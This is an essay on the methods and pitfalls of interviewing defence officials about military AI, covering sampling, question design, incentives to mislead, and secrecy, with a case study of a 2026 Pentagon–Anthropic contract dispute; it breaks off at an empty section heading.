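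Researchers can sometimes narrow the range by comparing the rank, office and public statements of officials who refused an interview with those of officials who agreed, or by asking interviewees how many of their colleagues would disagree with them. Neither method is very reliable. Interviewees, for example, may mostly know colleagues who think as they do.

How much the error matters depends on the forecast. If one minister will decide, the share of officials who favor full autonomy may be of little use in predicting the decision. It is more useful for predicting whether the ministry would resist or welcome the minister's order.

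### Asking

Jeffrey Berry, a political scientist who studied lobbyists, argued in *Validity and Reliability Issues in Elite Interviewing* (2002) for open-ended questions, which let people answer in their own way. He thought them potentially the most valuable kind of elite interviewing but also the riskiest, because the interviewer has to decide on the spot when to interrupt, when to probe and when to let someone wander. Closed questions are often too easy to answer. Nearly any official will say yes to "Do you support human control of weapons?" but will have to think harder about "What would have to change before your ministry let a weapon choose its own targets?" The answer might reveal a condition that no document mentions.

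Good questions are short and ask one thing at a time. "Does a person approve and supervise each strike?" is two questions, and the difference between approving and supervising caused confusion in the Finnish survey. Vague words such as "usually" or "recently" also cause trouble, so Widner suggests asking how many times something happened in a particular year.

Asking interviewees to recall a particular moment also helps. In late 2015 Widner's program asked two people about the American military's help with logistics during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The first, asked how useful the help had been, called it irrelevant because the epidemic ended before the treatment centers were ready. A second interviewer asked the other person to think back to August and September 2014, when cases in Liberia were soaring. This person recalled that models had predicted more than a million infections,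 that the military had prepared for that, and that the visible presence of a big power had lifted morale. The answers came from different people, so the question may not be the only reason they differ, but the second is much better evidence of what officials intended at the time.

Interviewees often overstate their own part in events. Berry cautioned that officials have their own purposes and no duty to be objective. He recommended checking their accounts against other sources and asking them what others did or what the case against their own position is. It also helps to establish early what an interviewee was in a position to know. Widner suggests asking people who joined late how they learned the reasons for a decision. They may be repeating gossip, but they may also have less of a reputation to defend.

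Interviewers should also ask about explanations they don't believe. A researcher who thinks fear of China drives a ministry's interest in autonomous weapons, and asks only about China, will find plenty of evidence for that view. The same interviewees might have talked as readily about recruiting shortages or pressure from suppliers if asked.

### Drawing out candor

Preparation is probably the best way to get past a stock answer. Menzies interviewed a former adviser who first blamed two other people for a policy blunder. After Menzies shared first-hand memories of the circumstances, the adviser conceded that the announcement had been a mistake, but changed "we" to a minister's name mid-sentence and went on to blame the prime minister's office. When Menzies described the mood in a room with two ministers at the time, the adviser also blamed an opposition politician. The interview gave Menzies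 a better idea of how an adviser in that job explains events, but not a definitive version of them. Someone without Menzies's memories could have used documents in the same way.

Letting people choose the topic relaxes them. Menzies asked interviewees to name in advance a policy they had worked on. Most chose more than one, often one they thought a success and one they thought a failure, though they could have picked only flattering cases. Officials who work on weapons might be less willing to discuss failures.

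Widner suggests asking the essential questions before the sensitive ones, in case an offended official ends the interview. She also recommends ending on something the person is proud of, partly to make a second interview possible. A second interview is often worthwhile because people remember more in the meantime, though they may also embellish. But wanting to return also gives the interviewer a reason to stay friendly, which can lead to softer questions.

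Promising anonymity can encourage people to talk, but personality and rules matter too. The interviewee closest to Menzies was guarded and later blamed the civil service code. Another, who knew Menzies less well and worked under the same code, felt free to discuss all but a few topics. Anonymity also makes it harder for readers to judge what a speaker knew.

A list experiment protects people more thoroughly. The researcher splits interviewees at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would let a weapon choose human targets." Each person says only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of the second group agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to admit it except those who agree with all five.

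This method needs far more people than most studies of officials include. If answers typically vary by about one statement, then with 20 officials in each group the standard error is about 0.32, which is about as large as the 30% the researcher is trying to measure. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 800 officials in each group. The method could work in a large survey of officers, but a ministry's weapons office is too small.

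Officials are sometimes candid even when the interviewer uses no special technique. Gonzalez-Ocantos expected Latin American judges to be embarrassed about having known little international law until human rights groups taught it to them, but many admitted it readily. Such admissions are stronger evidence than boasts because they make the speaker look worse, though an official may admit a small fault to hide a larger one.

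### From recording to report

A recording captures an official's exact words, but some officials talk more freely without one. Either way, the researcher should write notes soon afterward. For 20 of the 22 interviews, Menzies wrote structured reflections within a day or two, noting who had seemed defensive and who had simply delivered a prepared speech, which a transcript might not show.

When accounts conflict, the first check is whether they describe the same event. In Widner's research on the Ebola epidemic, one person said that Tom Frieden, director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had persuaded Liberia's president to adopt an emergency management system. Another said that a CDC team had begun setting it up in July. According to records, the president appointed the system's head on August 10 and met Frieden around August 24. Both people could be right if something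 shook the president's confidence between those dates, so the next step was to ask what had happened in mid-August.

The researcher then codes the transcripts, labeling passages so they can be compared. For military AI, a coder might mark each mention of human control as "approves each strike," "can stop the weapon" or "unclear." Two people should code the same passages independently, but their raw agreement can be misleading because some of it may be due to chance. Suppose that they use only two labels and agree on 80 of 100 passages, and that each gives "approves each strike" to 70% of passages. They would agree on 58 by chance. Cohen's kappa, the standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives 22/42, or 0.52. That is mediocre and probably means the labels need clearer definitions.

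Published studies leave out much of what readers would need to judge how officials were chosen and questioned. *Elite Interviewing in Political Science* covers 145 articles, all read in full along with their appendices. Of these, 37 (26%) didn't report how many interviews they used, and the rest reported between 2 and 513. About 71% didn't describe how they recruited people, and about half of those that did had used snowball recruitment. About 82% gave no list of interviewees, even by job, and only 10% published their questions. So a reader usually can't tell who refused, and the calculation about the 100 officials depends on knowing that.

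The articles came from 13 leading journals, so the figures exclude books, where authors have more room to explain their methods. The figures also cover political science as a whole, and only 22% of the articles were about international relations. Defense ministries may be harder to study than the average subject.

Practice has improved in some ways. Half of the articles that mention approval by an ethics board date from 2023, and the earliest dates from 2014. Nearly all the articles that disclose their interview questions appeared in 2018 or later. But some articles from throughout the period, 2000 to 2023, leave out the number of interviews.

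One remedy is an appendix on interview methods, which 30% of the articles had. Bleich and Pekkanen (2015) proposed an "Interview Methods Appendix" in *Data Access, Research Transparency, and Interviews*. *Elite Interviewing in Political Science* recommends that it cover at least how interviewees were chosen, how many there were, the form of the interviews, consent and ethical review, and the steps taken to protect identities. Articles with an online appendix were significantly more likely to list their interviewees and explain their decisions about anonymity. That may be partly because careful researchers are more likely to write appendices, so requiring one might achieve less than the correlation suggests.

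The main objection to full disclosure is that it can hurt interviewees. If a dozen lawyers worked on a weapons directive, a list that includes "ministry lawyer, interviewed in March" may let an employer work out who talked, and in some countries the lawyer could face prosecution. Publishing transcripts is riskier still, since colleagues may recognize a turn of phrase. Of the 145 articles, two offered transcripts or recordings on request, and three cited ethics rules or the sensitivity of the topic as reasons for not sharing theirs.

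The other objection is that preparing transcripts for an archive is a lot of work for someone working alone, who must get consent, remove identifying details and format the files. The study therefore stops short of requiring detailed appendices.

Neither objection applies much to reporting how many people the researcher approached and how many refused, if the groups are broad enough that nobody can be identified. A researcher who keeps a log from the start can produce these counts in an hour. For example, a report could say, "We approached 40 serving officials and 6 agreed; we approached 25 retired officials and 18 agreed." Readers could then see that three quarters of the interviewees no longer work for the government.

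## When do officials have reason to mislead an interviewer?

An official may have reason to mislead even a researcher who has chosen the right person to interview, agreed on terms and asked good questions. What the official says can reach rival governments, legislators and companies that are bargaining with the official's government, and the truth can weaken that government's position.

### Why states misrepresent what they know

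The political scientist James Fearon set out the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is wasteful, so two states that could foresee its outcome would usually both do better by agreeing to that outcome in advance. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 20 in the fighting. War is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 30. Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to find such a split.

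One of his answers is that each state knows things the other doesn't, such as the quality of its plans or how much loss it would accept, and can gain by misrepresenting them. A state that would lose only 5 by fighting can reject any offer under 45. A state that would lose 20 has reason to claim it would lose only 5, because it might then get 45 instead of 30. The other side knows this and discounts all such claims, including the true ones. Both may then hold out for too much and end up fighting.

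One of Fearon's examples is Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Russian leaders were confident of winning, while Japanese commanders, who knew their own forces better, thought the odds were about even. Telling the Russians so would have achieved little, because a weaker Japan would have made the same claim. Explaining the plans behind the estimate would have helped Russia counter them.

Military AI probably makes this problem worse. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how well a targeting model works. A government that wants to prove its model works well has to demonstrate it, which shows rivals how to counter it.

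Fearon also described commitment problems, which arise when a state would later be better off breaking a promise and everyone knows it. An official can describe this year's plan truthfully, and the answer can still be a poor basis for predicting what the government will do in 2030, because the government can't bind its successors.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement the speaker gives up nothing by making, so honest and dishonest speakers can both make it. Most statements about military AI are cheap talk, including "we will always keep a human in the loop" and "our system is years ahead." So is much of what Chinese officials say in public about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

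*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a message can carry information even when lying carries no direct penalty, if the speaker and the listener want similar things. It carries less as their interests diverge. For example, the United States, Britain, France and China have all said that a human will take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. A senior defense official repeated the American pledge in *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The pledge is easy to make, but it is fairly believable because few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war. It still leaves room for AI to choose the options that a president sees.

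A costly signal is an act that a state with different intentions would not find worth imitating. Suppose a government invites foreign inspectors to check that a person must approve every shot its drones take. If the claim is true, the government loses 1 unit from the visit, in trouble and leaked secrets. If the claim is false, it has to build a second set of software for show, which costs 10 units. If the inspectors' trust is worth 5 units, only an honest government gains by inviting them. If it is worth 15, a dishonest government gains too, so the invitation is no longer evidence that the claim is true.

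An expensive act may also fail to distinguish the two kinds of state. A state needs chips, data centers and engineers whether it wants AI to defend its own border or to invade another country. A large AI budget shows that a government is serious about AI, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the government's aims are defensive or aggressive.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes what a state spends immediately, such as the price of a weapon, from what it loses only if it breaks its word. American law creates some losses of the second kind. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must report to Congress every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and must explain any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. An official who lies in such a report risks being investigated and losing the goodwill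 of the congressional committee that receives it, so a claim in the report deserves more trust than the same claim in a press statement.

### Who else is listening

Officials care about the people who will read the research, and rarely care much what the researcher thinks of them. Different readers give officials reasons to slant their answers in different ways.

| Audience | Likely pull on the answer |
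|---|---|
| Rivals | Exaggerate systems meant to deter, and hide those meant to surprise |
| Allies | Stress human control, legality and how well the systems would work with theirs |
| Legislators who vote money | Exaggerate the threat and the promise of the program, and play down delays |
| Voters | Play down autonomy and the risk to civilians |
| Suppliers | Exaggerate the government's resolve and its choice of other suppliers |
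| Superiors | Repeat the official line, and exaggerate enthusiasm and progress |

Dealing with suppliers can give officials a reason to mislead. In February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, Hegseth told the company's leaders that he had many other vendors to choose from. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that, around the same time, a senior official admitted anonymously that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government uses. Hegseth may have been literally right that other vendors existed, but a researcher who heard only his account would have badly underestimated how hard it would be for the Pentagon to end the relationship.

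Pressure from superiors can be official policy. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Hegseth signed on January 9. In it, he ordered officials to measure how much units use AI systems and to base future funding mainly on those measures. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a review of their resources. A program manager who tells a researcher that soldiers rarely open the software therefore puts funding at risk. The Australian headquarters that briefed its commander on a system it wasn't using had a weaker incentive than such a manager has.

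### Understating, overstating and sincere error

Officials understate a program when attention would bring sanctions, protests, a rival's countermeasures or a legislator's questions. India's assurances before its 1998 nuclear tests are a well-known example. With AI, an official can often understate a program without lying. "A person supervises the system" is true whether that person approves every shot or watches forty drones and could stop any of them.

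Officials may exaggerate their own military's capabilities to deter a rival. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when the Soviet Union had only a handful that could reach the United States. Officials may also exaggerate a rival's capabilities to win funding. Those who want money for autonomous weapons, for example, have reason to describe Russia's or China's as nearly ready.

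The same official may have reason to exaggerate AI's effects to one audience and play them down to another. An official might tell a committee that autonomy will transform war, and tell a newspaper in the same week that little will change because people will stay in charge. Comparing what an official told two audiences is an easy way to detect this, even when the researcher doesn't know which version is true.

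Some officials mislead interviewers because they have misled themselves. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a traffic accident lawsuit. They told one person to bargain for the victim and the other for the driver, and paid them for correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. When people learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterward. Those who knew their side in advance had apparently interpreted the evidence in its favor, even though they would have earned more by guessing accurately.

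An official who has spent three years defending a weapons policy has read every file with that defense in mind. Such a person could greatly overstate how well people supervise a weapon and sincerely believe it. This is another reason to ask about specific events, since people deceive themselves more easily about judgments, such as whether control is "meaningful", than about dates and numbers.

### Can anyone know what a state intends?

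Some scholars think better questions can't solve the problem. Sebastian Rosato argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that great powers can almost never be confident that their rivals mean well. Intentions exist in the minds of a few leaders who have reason to hide them. Outsiders try to infer them from a state's ideology, arms control agreements or choice of weapons, but aggressive and peaceful states may share all of these. Even a correct inference may become outdated, because leaders change their minds and lose office.

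Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied in *International Security*, in an exchange titled *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2016). Kydd had earlier explained the end of the Cold War as a series of costly signals, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Mikhail Gorbachev gave up whole classes of missiles and withdrew troops from Eastern Europe, which would have severely set back a Soviet leader who was planning to attack. Haas's work emphasizes ideology. Leaders tend to feel less threatened by states that share their political beliefs, and Haas thinks those beliefs help predict what a state will do.

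Much of the disagreement is about how sure one has to be. Rosato sets a high bar because a state that wrongly trusts a rival may not survive. A forecaster can use much weaker evidence. Moving from a 50% to a 70% estimate that a state will let weapons choose human targets is progress, even though 70% is far from certain. But Rosato's point that the same act often fits opposite intentions applies to forecasters too, and such evidence shouldn't change a forecast at all.

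Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines which evidence governments have used to judge their adversaries' intentions. It draws on records of how Britain assessed Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and how the Carter and second-term Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union. Political leaders relied heavily on their own beliefs and on personal impressions of their counterparts. Intelligence services mostly counted weapons, which they were good at. Neither group consistently gave costly signals the weight they should have in theory.

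After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon." Reagan also formed a favorable view of Gorbachev in person, and he turned out to be largely right. Personal impressions can therefore be useful, but leaders trusted them whether or not they were accurate. Researchers who interview officials could make the same mistake, because a frank, likable colonel leaves a stronger impression than a table of appropriations.

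### What the Pentagon said and what it asked Anthropic to sign

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic offers a rare chance to compare officials' statements with their private correspondence, because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its records.

On February 26, the day before a deadline for Anthropic to give in, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, posted that the Pentagon had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. He wrote that it also did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement." In the same post he demanded the use of Claude "for all lawful purposes." He did not say what those purposes were, according to AP's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026).

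Parnell's denial could be true even if the Pentagon wanted exactly what Anthropic was refusing to supply. Directive 3000.09 counts a commander's decision to launch as human judgment, and someone could call that human involvement.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the contract wording to fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

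Both bans had been in the terms for military users all along, including when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then its 2025 contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the bans and couldn't directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

Hegseth's January memorandum turned the demand into general policy by giving officials 180 days, until July 8, to put the "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. His stated reasons were that the military should not use models with ideological "tuning" and needed models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." The passage doesn't mention weapons or surveillance, and it covers software for writing memos as well as for planning strikes.

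In the same memorandum, he launched a project to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution," and referred to further initiatives in a classified annex. He also wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment," meaning models that don't reliably do what their users want. Anthropic had based its case for its limits largely on the risk of imperfect alignment.

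### How each side explained the gap

If the Pentagon didn't want the two uses, Anthropic could reasonably ask why it wouldn't sign a contract that ruled them out. A senior official told Axios that both categories had a large gray area around them, and that the military couldn't negotiate each case with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly refusing a task. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, later argued from principle that a company may decline the government's business but can't work its way into military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations."

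Anthropic said that "lawful" was too weak a limit. In an email to the Pentagon, it argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address." In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive stressed how much military work Claude already did. He wrote that the two exceptions had not, as far as he knew, slowed its adoption, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on making autonomous weapons more reliable.

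The Pentagon and Anthropic gave accounts of the same events that can't both be right. A defense official told the Washington Post that a Pentagon negotiator had asked whether Claude could help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei had answered, in effect, that they could call and work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had already agreed to missile defense. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, later swore in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said on December 4, 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call for permission in real time to get an exception. The Post's source had placed the missile conversation in January. There may have been two conversations, or one of the accounts has the wrong month.

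They also disagreed about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in it. Anthropic told Axios that it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, and had discussed only routine technical matters with its industry partners. In August, the pseudonymous military commentator CDR Salamander (2026) complained in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* that there were still few firsthand reports from either side, especially about details.

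Anthropic had its own motives, since its stance pleased its employees and could help it recruit. But refusing was also a financial risk, and Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Taking that risk is evidence that it cared about the limits, its reputation for having them, or both.

Someone on the Pentagon's side acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic was also a useful way to set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. An official who wanted those companies to give way would have insisted on the clause whether or not anyone planned to use Claude in a weapon.

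### What the records revealed

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and made two threats. If Anthropic didn't accept the wording, the Pentagon might label it a supply-chain risk, meaning that an adversary could use its products to sabotage national security systems. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force the company to supply Claude because the country couldn't do without it. It is hard to believe that one supplier is both a security risk and indispensable, so at least one threat was probably a bargaining tactic.

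Trump announced a government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. Soon afterward, Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The legal notice that followed was much narrower, covering purchases for national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the vast majority were unaffected. A researcher who relied on Hegseth's post would have overstated the policy's scope.

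The clearest contradiction came from Michael. In a memorandum dated March 2, he described Anthropic as an "unacceptable" threat that might disable its model or change the model's behavior during a war. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

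Judge Rita Lin ruled in California on August 27 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She thought officials would probably have reached a quiet deal once they had made an example of the company. If she is right, the reasons in Michael's memorandum were written mainly to justify a decision that the president and Hegseth had already announced.

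Another court was more sympathetic to the officials. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The same court had said in April that it was reluctant to second-guess how the military obtains AI during a war. Neither court had to decide what the Pentagon wanted to do with autonomous weapons.

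The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar Anthropic's products from defense work. In September officials expected to move all classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

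### Why the wording does not reveal the plan

The gap between Parnell's denial and the contract doesn't prove that the Pentagon secretly plans to put Claude into weapons that choose their own targets. A Pentagon with that plan would demand "all lawful uses" and tell reporters it had no interest in the forbidden ones. So would a Pentagon that had no plan to use Claude for either purpose but didn't want a supplier to limit what it could do later.

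Suppose an analyst thinks the first kind of Pentagon is four times as likely as the second, and that either kind would insist on this wording 90% of the time. Out of 50 Pentagons, 40 would be the first kind and 10 the second. The wording would come from 36 of the first kind and 9 of the second, so the odds stay at four to one.

When the Pentagon refused, it gave up the only advanced AI model on its classified networks during a war. This is good evidence that it badly wanted something. But the loss would have been the same whether it wanted freedom to act as it chose in future, obedience from other suppliers, revenge for bad publicity or a particular weapon, so the loss doesn't show which of these it wanted.

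Other evidence counts slightly against a secret plan for Claude. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its model, so officials planning to break the rule might have done better to keep quiet than to start a public fight. They could also have used another supplier. Axios reported that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms at every level of classification and had bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. On the other hand, officials who feared a lawsuit or a whistleblower might have wanted the restriction gone first. The Pentagon's announced ambitions for autonomous warfare don't depend on Claude.

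The draft contract that Michael thought was "very close" would be more revealing than either side's public statements. A Pentagon with a secret plan for autonomous weapons would have found it hard to accept any real ban on them, but one that mainly objected to asking permission might have accepted a clearly defined ban that didn't require it to ask. An interviewer who reached either negotiator should ask what the draft would have forbidden, and then which projects planned for the next two years it would have stopped.

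## What does secrecy keep even from a candid interview?

An official who wants to be honest with a researcher may still give a wrong answer, or none. Some officials have never heard of the program in question and might say "we have no such program." Others know about it but would break the law by describing it, and might say "I can't discuss that." Still others can discuss it only in words a press office has approved, such as "our policy requires appropriate human judgment." If an official doesn't know about a program, someone else might. The researcher can respond to a legal restriction by asking about a related subject that isn't secret. Approved wording is good evidence of the official position, but pressing the speaker for more rarely works.

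### How a program stays hidden from the officials around it

The United States publishes more about its secrecy rules than most countries do. It sorts secrets into Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage disclosure could do. About 1.3 million Americans had a Top Secret clearance in 2017, far too many to trust with everything at that level. So officials must also have a "need to know," meaning their work depends on the information.

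Agencies further protect their most sensitive secrets through compartmentation, giving each official only the secret information their own task requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) explains that a compartment is a control system inside a classification level and can have sub-compartments. The Pentagon's version is the special access program, which the Federation of American Scientists (2013) sorts by how much outsiders may learn. The Pentagon admits that an "acknowledged" program exists, but the existence of an "unacknowledged" one is secret, as it once was for Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket for missile defense. The Pentagon is allowed to tell only eight senior members of Congress about a "waived" program, so the other 527 voting members could honestly tell an interviewer they had never heard of it.

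The less likely an official is to know about a secret program, the less their honest denial should change a forecast. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a program exists, and that a certain official would have a 5% chance of knowing about it if it did. The official's honest denial lowers the estimate only to about 29%. If the official would have had a 90% chance of knowing, the same denial would lower it to about 4%.

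Some denials are insincere. A 1992 draft of the Pentagon's rules for contractors, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Cover Stories*, allowed false accounts of unacknowledged programs as long as they were "believable" and revealed nothing about the real work.

### What Truman and Shevardnadze were in a position to say

During the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman was investigating military spending when he found large sums he couldn't explain. The money was paying for the Manhattan Project, which was building the atomic bomb. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he asked Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who said only that it was secret for national security reasons. Truman trusted Stimson and dropped the matter.

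Truman became vice president in January 1945 and still knew no details of the atomic bomb project when Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president on April 12. He got his first full briefing on April 25, which included a memo by General Leslie Groves, the head of the project (Wellerstein, *The Most Awful Responsibility*). Secretary of War Henry Stimson's *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) predicted that the United States would probably finish the weapon within four months and that one bomb could destroy a city. It also said that few scientists knew the whole process, although many knew parts of it. The United States bombed Hiroshima 103 days after the briefing.

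If an interviewer had asked Vice President Truman about such a weapon in March, he would probably have said, honestly, that he knew nothing about it. But he could have mentioned the unexplained money and Stimson's refusal to discuss it. Officials outside a program sometimes know which questions a superior told them to stop asking.

The Soviet biological weapons program shows how approved words work. In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors told Soviet officials that they had information about a large secret program. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Politburo, wrote the next day to Mikhail Gorbachev and Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister. The letter gave Gorbachev some details, but it is unclear how much he already knew.

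*Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990) was drafted that summer for a meeting with the American secretary of state. It states, "We have no biological weapons," and adds that "at present" nothing in the Soviet Union breached the treaty banning them. The Soviet Union did have a biological weapons program, as Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Shevardnadze had received Zaikov's letter, so he knew something about the program, but nobody could have worked out from the text how much of it he believed.

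Scientists and managers from the program's civilian branch later described their work in detail. But even the managers had lacked the clearances to learn about the high-level decisions behind it, so they knew a lot about what the Soviet Union could do but little about what its leaders intended.

### What former officials may say, and to whom

Leaving government doesn't end the duty of secrecy. Americans with access to classified information sign an agreement that binds them for life. Those who have seen compartmented intelligence also agree to submit for review anything they write that touches on it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not argue that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take all his earnings from the book.

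Former officials can't submit unscripted answers for security review, so careful ones will avoid subjects close to classified ones and decline to discuss a good deal that isn't secret. Their interviews may also repeat what their published memoirs say, because reviewers have already cleared those passages.

Speaking to a foreigner adds to the risk. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) has sections on polygraphs, debriefing people who leave a program, and reporting foreign travel, including private trips. An official under such rules may turn down a harmless conversation abroad to avoid paperwork or suspicion.

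China's revised anti-espionage law, in force since July 2023, makes the risk of an interview much harder to judge. It extends the law beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data and materials related to national security and national interests, without defining those interests. Espionage in China can carry a life sentence or, in the gravest cases, death. In May 2023 Chinese authorities publicized raids on Capvision, a company that arranged paid conversations between clients and specialists, which is close to what an interview researcher does.

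A Chinese defense scholar who discusses published doctrine with a foreign researcher may not be breaking any law, but neither of them can be sure. Some researchers will therefore rely on published writing instead of interviews, and the people who still agree to talk are more likely to have official permission.

### What the researcher owes the source

Informed consent means the official understands what the researcher will do with the interview and what could go wrong. For someone who holds secrets, the risks include losing their clearance, job or freedom. The researcher should say plainly that they don't want classified information, and stop the conversation if the official seems about to reveal some.

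Researchers should also avoid promising more confidentiality than the law allows. Between 2001 and 2006 a Boston College project recorded former paramilitaries talking about the conflict in Northern Ireland and promised to keep each recording confidential until the speaker died. In 2011 American prosecutors, acting for the British authorities, demanded some of the recordings, and the courts made the college hand some over. Researchers can reduce this risk by not recording, by destroying recordings once they have checked their notes, and by encrypting transcripts and storing names separately. They should also avoid contacting officials through work accounts, which employers can read.

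Describing an anonymous source as "a lawyer who worked on the weapons directive" tells readers that the source was close to the decision, but it also helps an employer with calendars and phone logs identify the lawyer. Calling the lawyer "a defense official" would be much safer, but thousands of people fit that description and most know nothing about the directive.

A trusted third party, such as a journal editor, can partly solve this by confirming who the speaker is without publishing the name. That assures readers that the lawyer exists and held the job, but they still can't ask the lawyer a follow-up question or notice that the lawyer had a grudge. A forecaster should give less weight to such testimony than to the same words from a named speaker, even if the researcher had good reasons for withholding the name.

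### How to read a refusal

An official's refusal to discuss a program doesn't confirm that the program exists if the official would also refuse when there was nothing to hide.

Suppose an interviewer asks an official about 100 rumored programs, 10 of which are real. The official always refuses to discuss the real ones. For the other 90, the official denies that the program exists nine times out of ten and refuses to discuss it the rest of the time. That makes 19 refusals, 10 of them about real programs, so a refusal raises the chance that a program is real from 10% to about 53%. If the official instead refused to discuss all 100, a refusal would leave the chance at 10%.

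This is why security offices want blanket refusals. *Cover Stories* mentions that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, advised its contractors to answer questions about its activities with "no comment" and then report the inquiry.

A researcher can make later refusals easier to interpret by asking at the start, "Which subjects would you decline to discuss whether or not there was anything to say?" If the official names autonomous weapons, a later refusal to discuss them is no evidence that there is something to hide. If the official doesn't name them, talks freely about drones for half an hour and then declines one question about target selection, the refusal may be such evidence, though the official may also be tired or unsure what they are allowed to say. Publishing this kind of refusal can hurt the source as much as publishing an answer, since a colleague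 could draw the same inference from it.

### What officials can still discuss

Officials can often explain how their government decides even when they can't describe what it is building. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. A researcher could ask who attends such a review, what information they want, and what would make them send a proposal back. The answers would help a forecaster estimate how much the review slows a program.

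A researcher can also usefully ask about training and organization, such as what operators practice doing when the software recommends a wrong target, or which office gained staff last year. If a course spends an hour on overruling the machine and three weeks on working faster with it, that suggests what commanders will expect in a war. Past decisions are even easier to ask about, because the people who argued about the 2012 directive may no longer have much to protect.

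An official can describe the normal review accurately without knowing that a compartmented program followed a different process. Answers that are harmless on their own can also reveal a secret when combined. Josh Wallin, a defense researcher quoted in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), made this point about declassified documents, which an adversary can piece together. Officials know this, so some will decline a question that looks innocent to the researcher.

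### Tighter access since 2025

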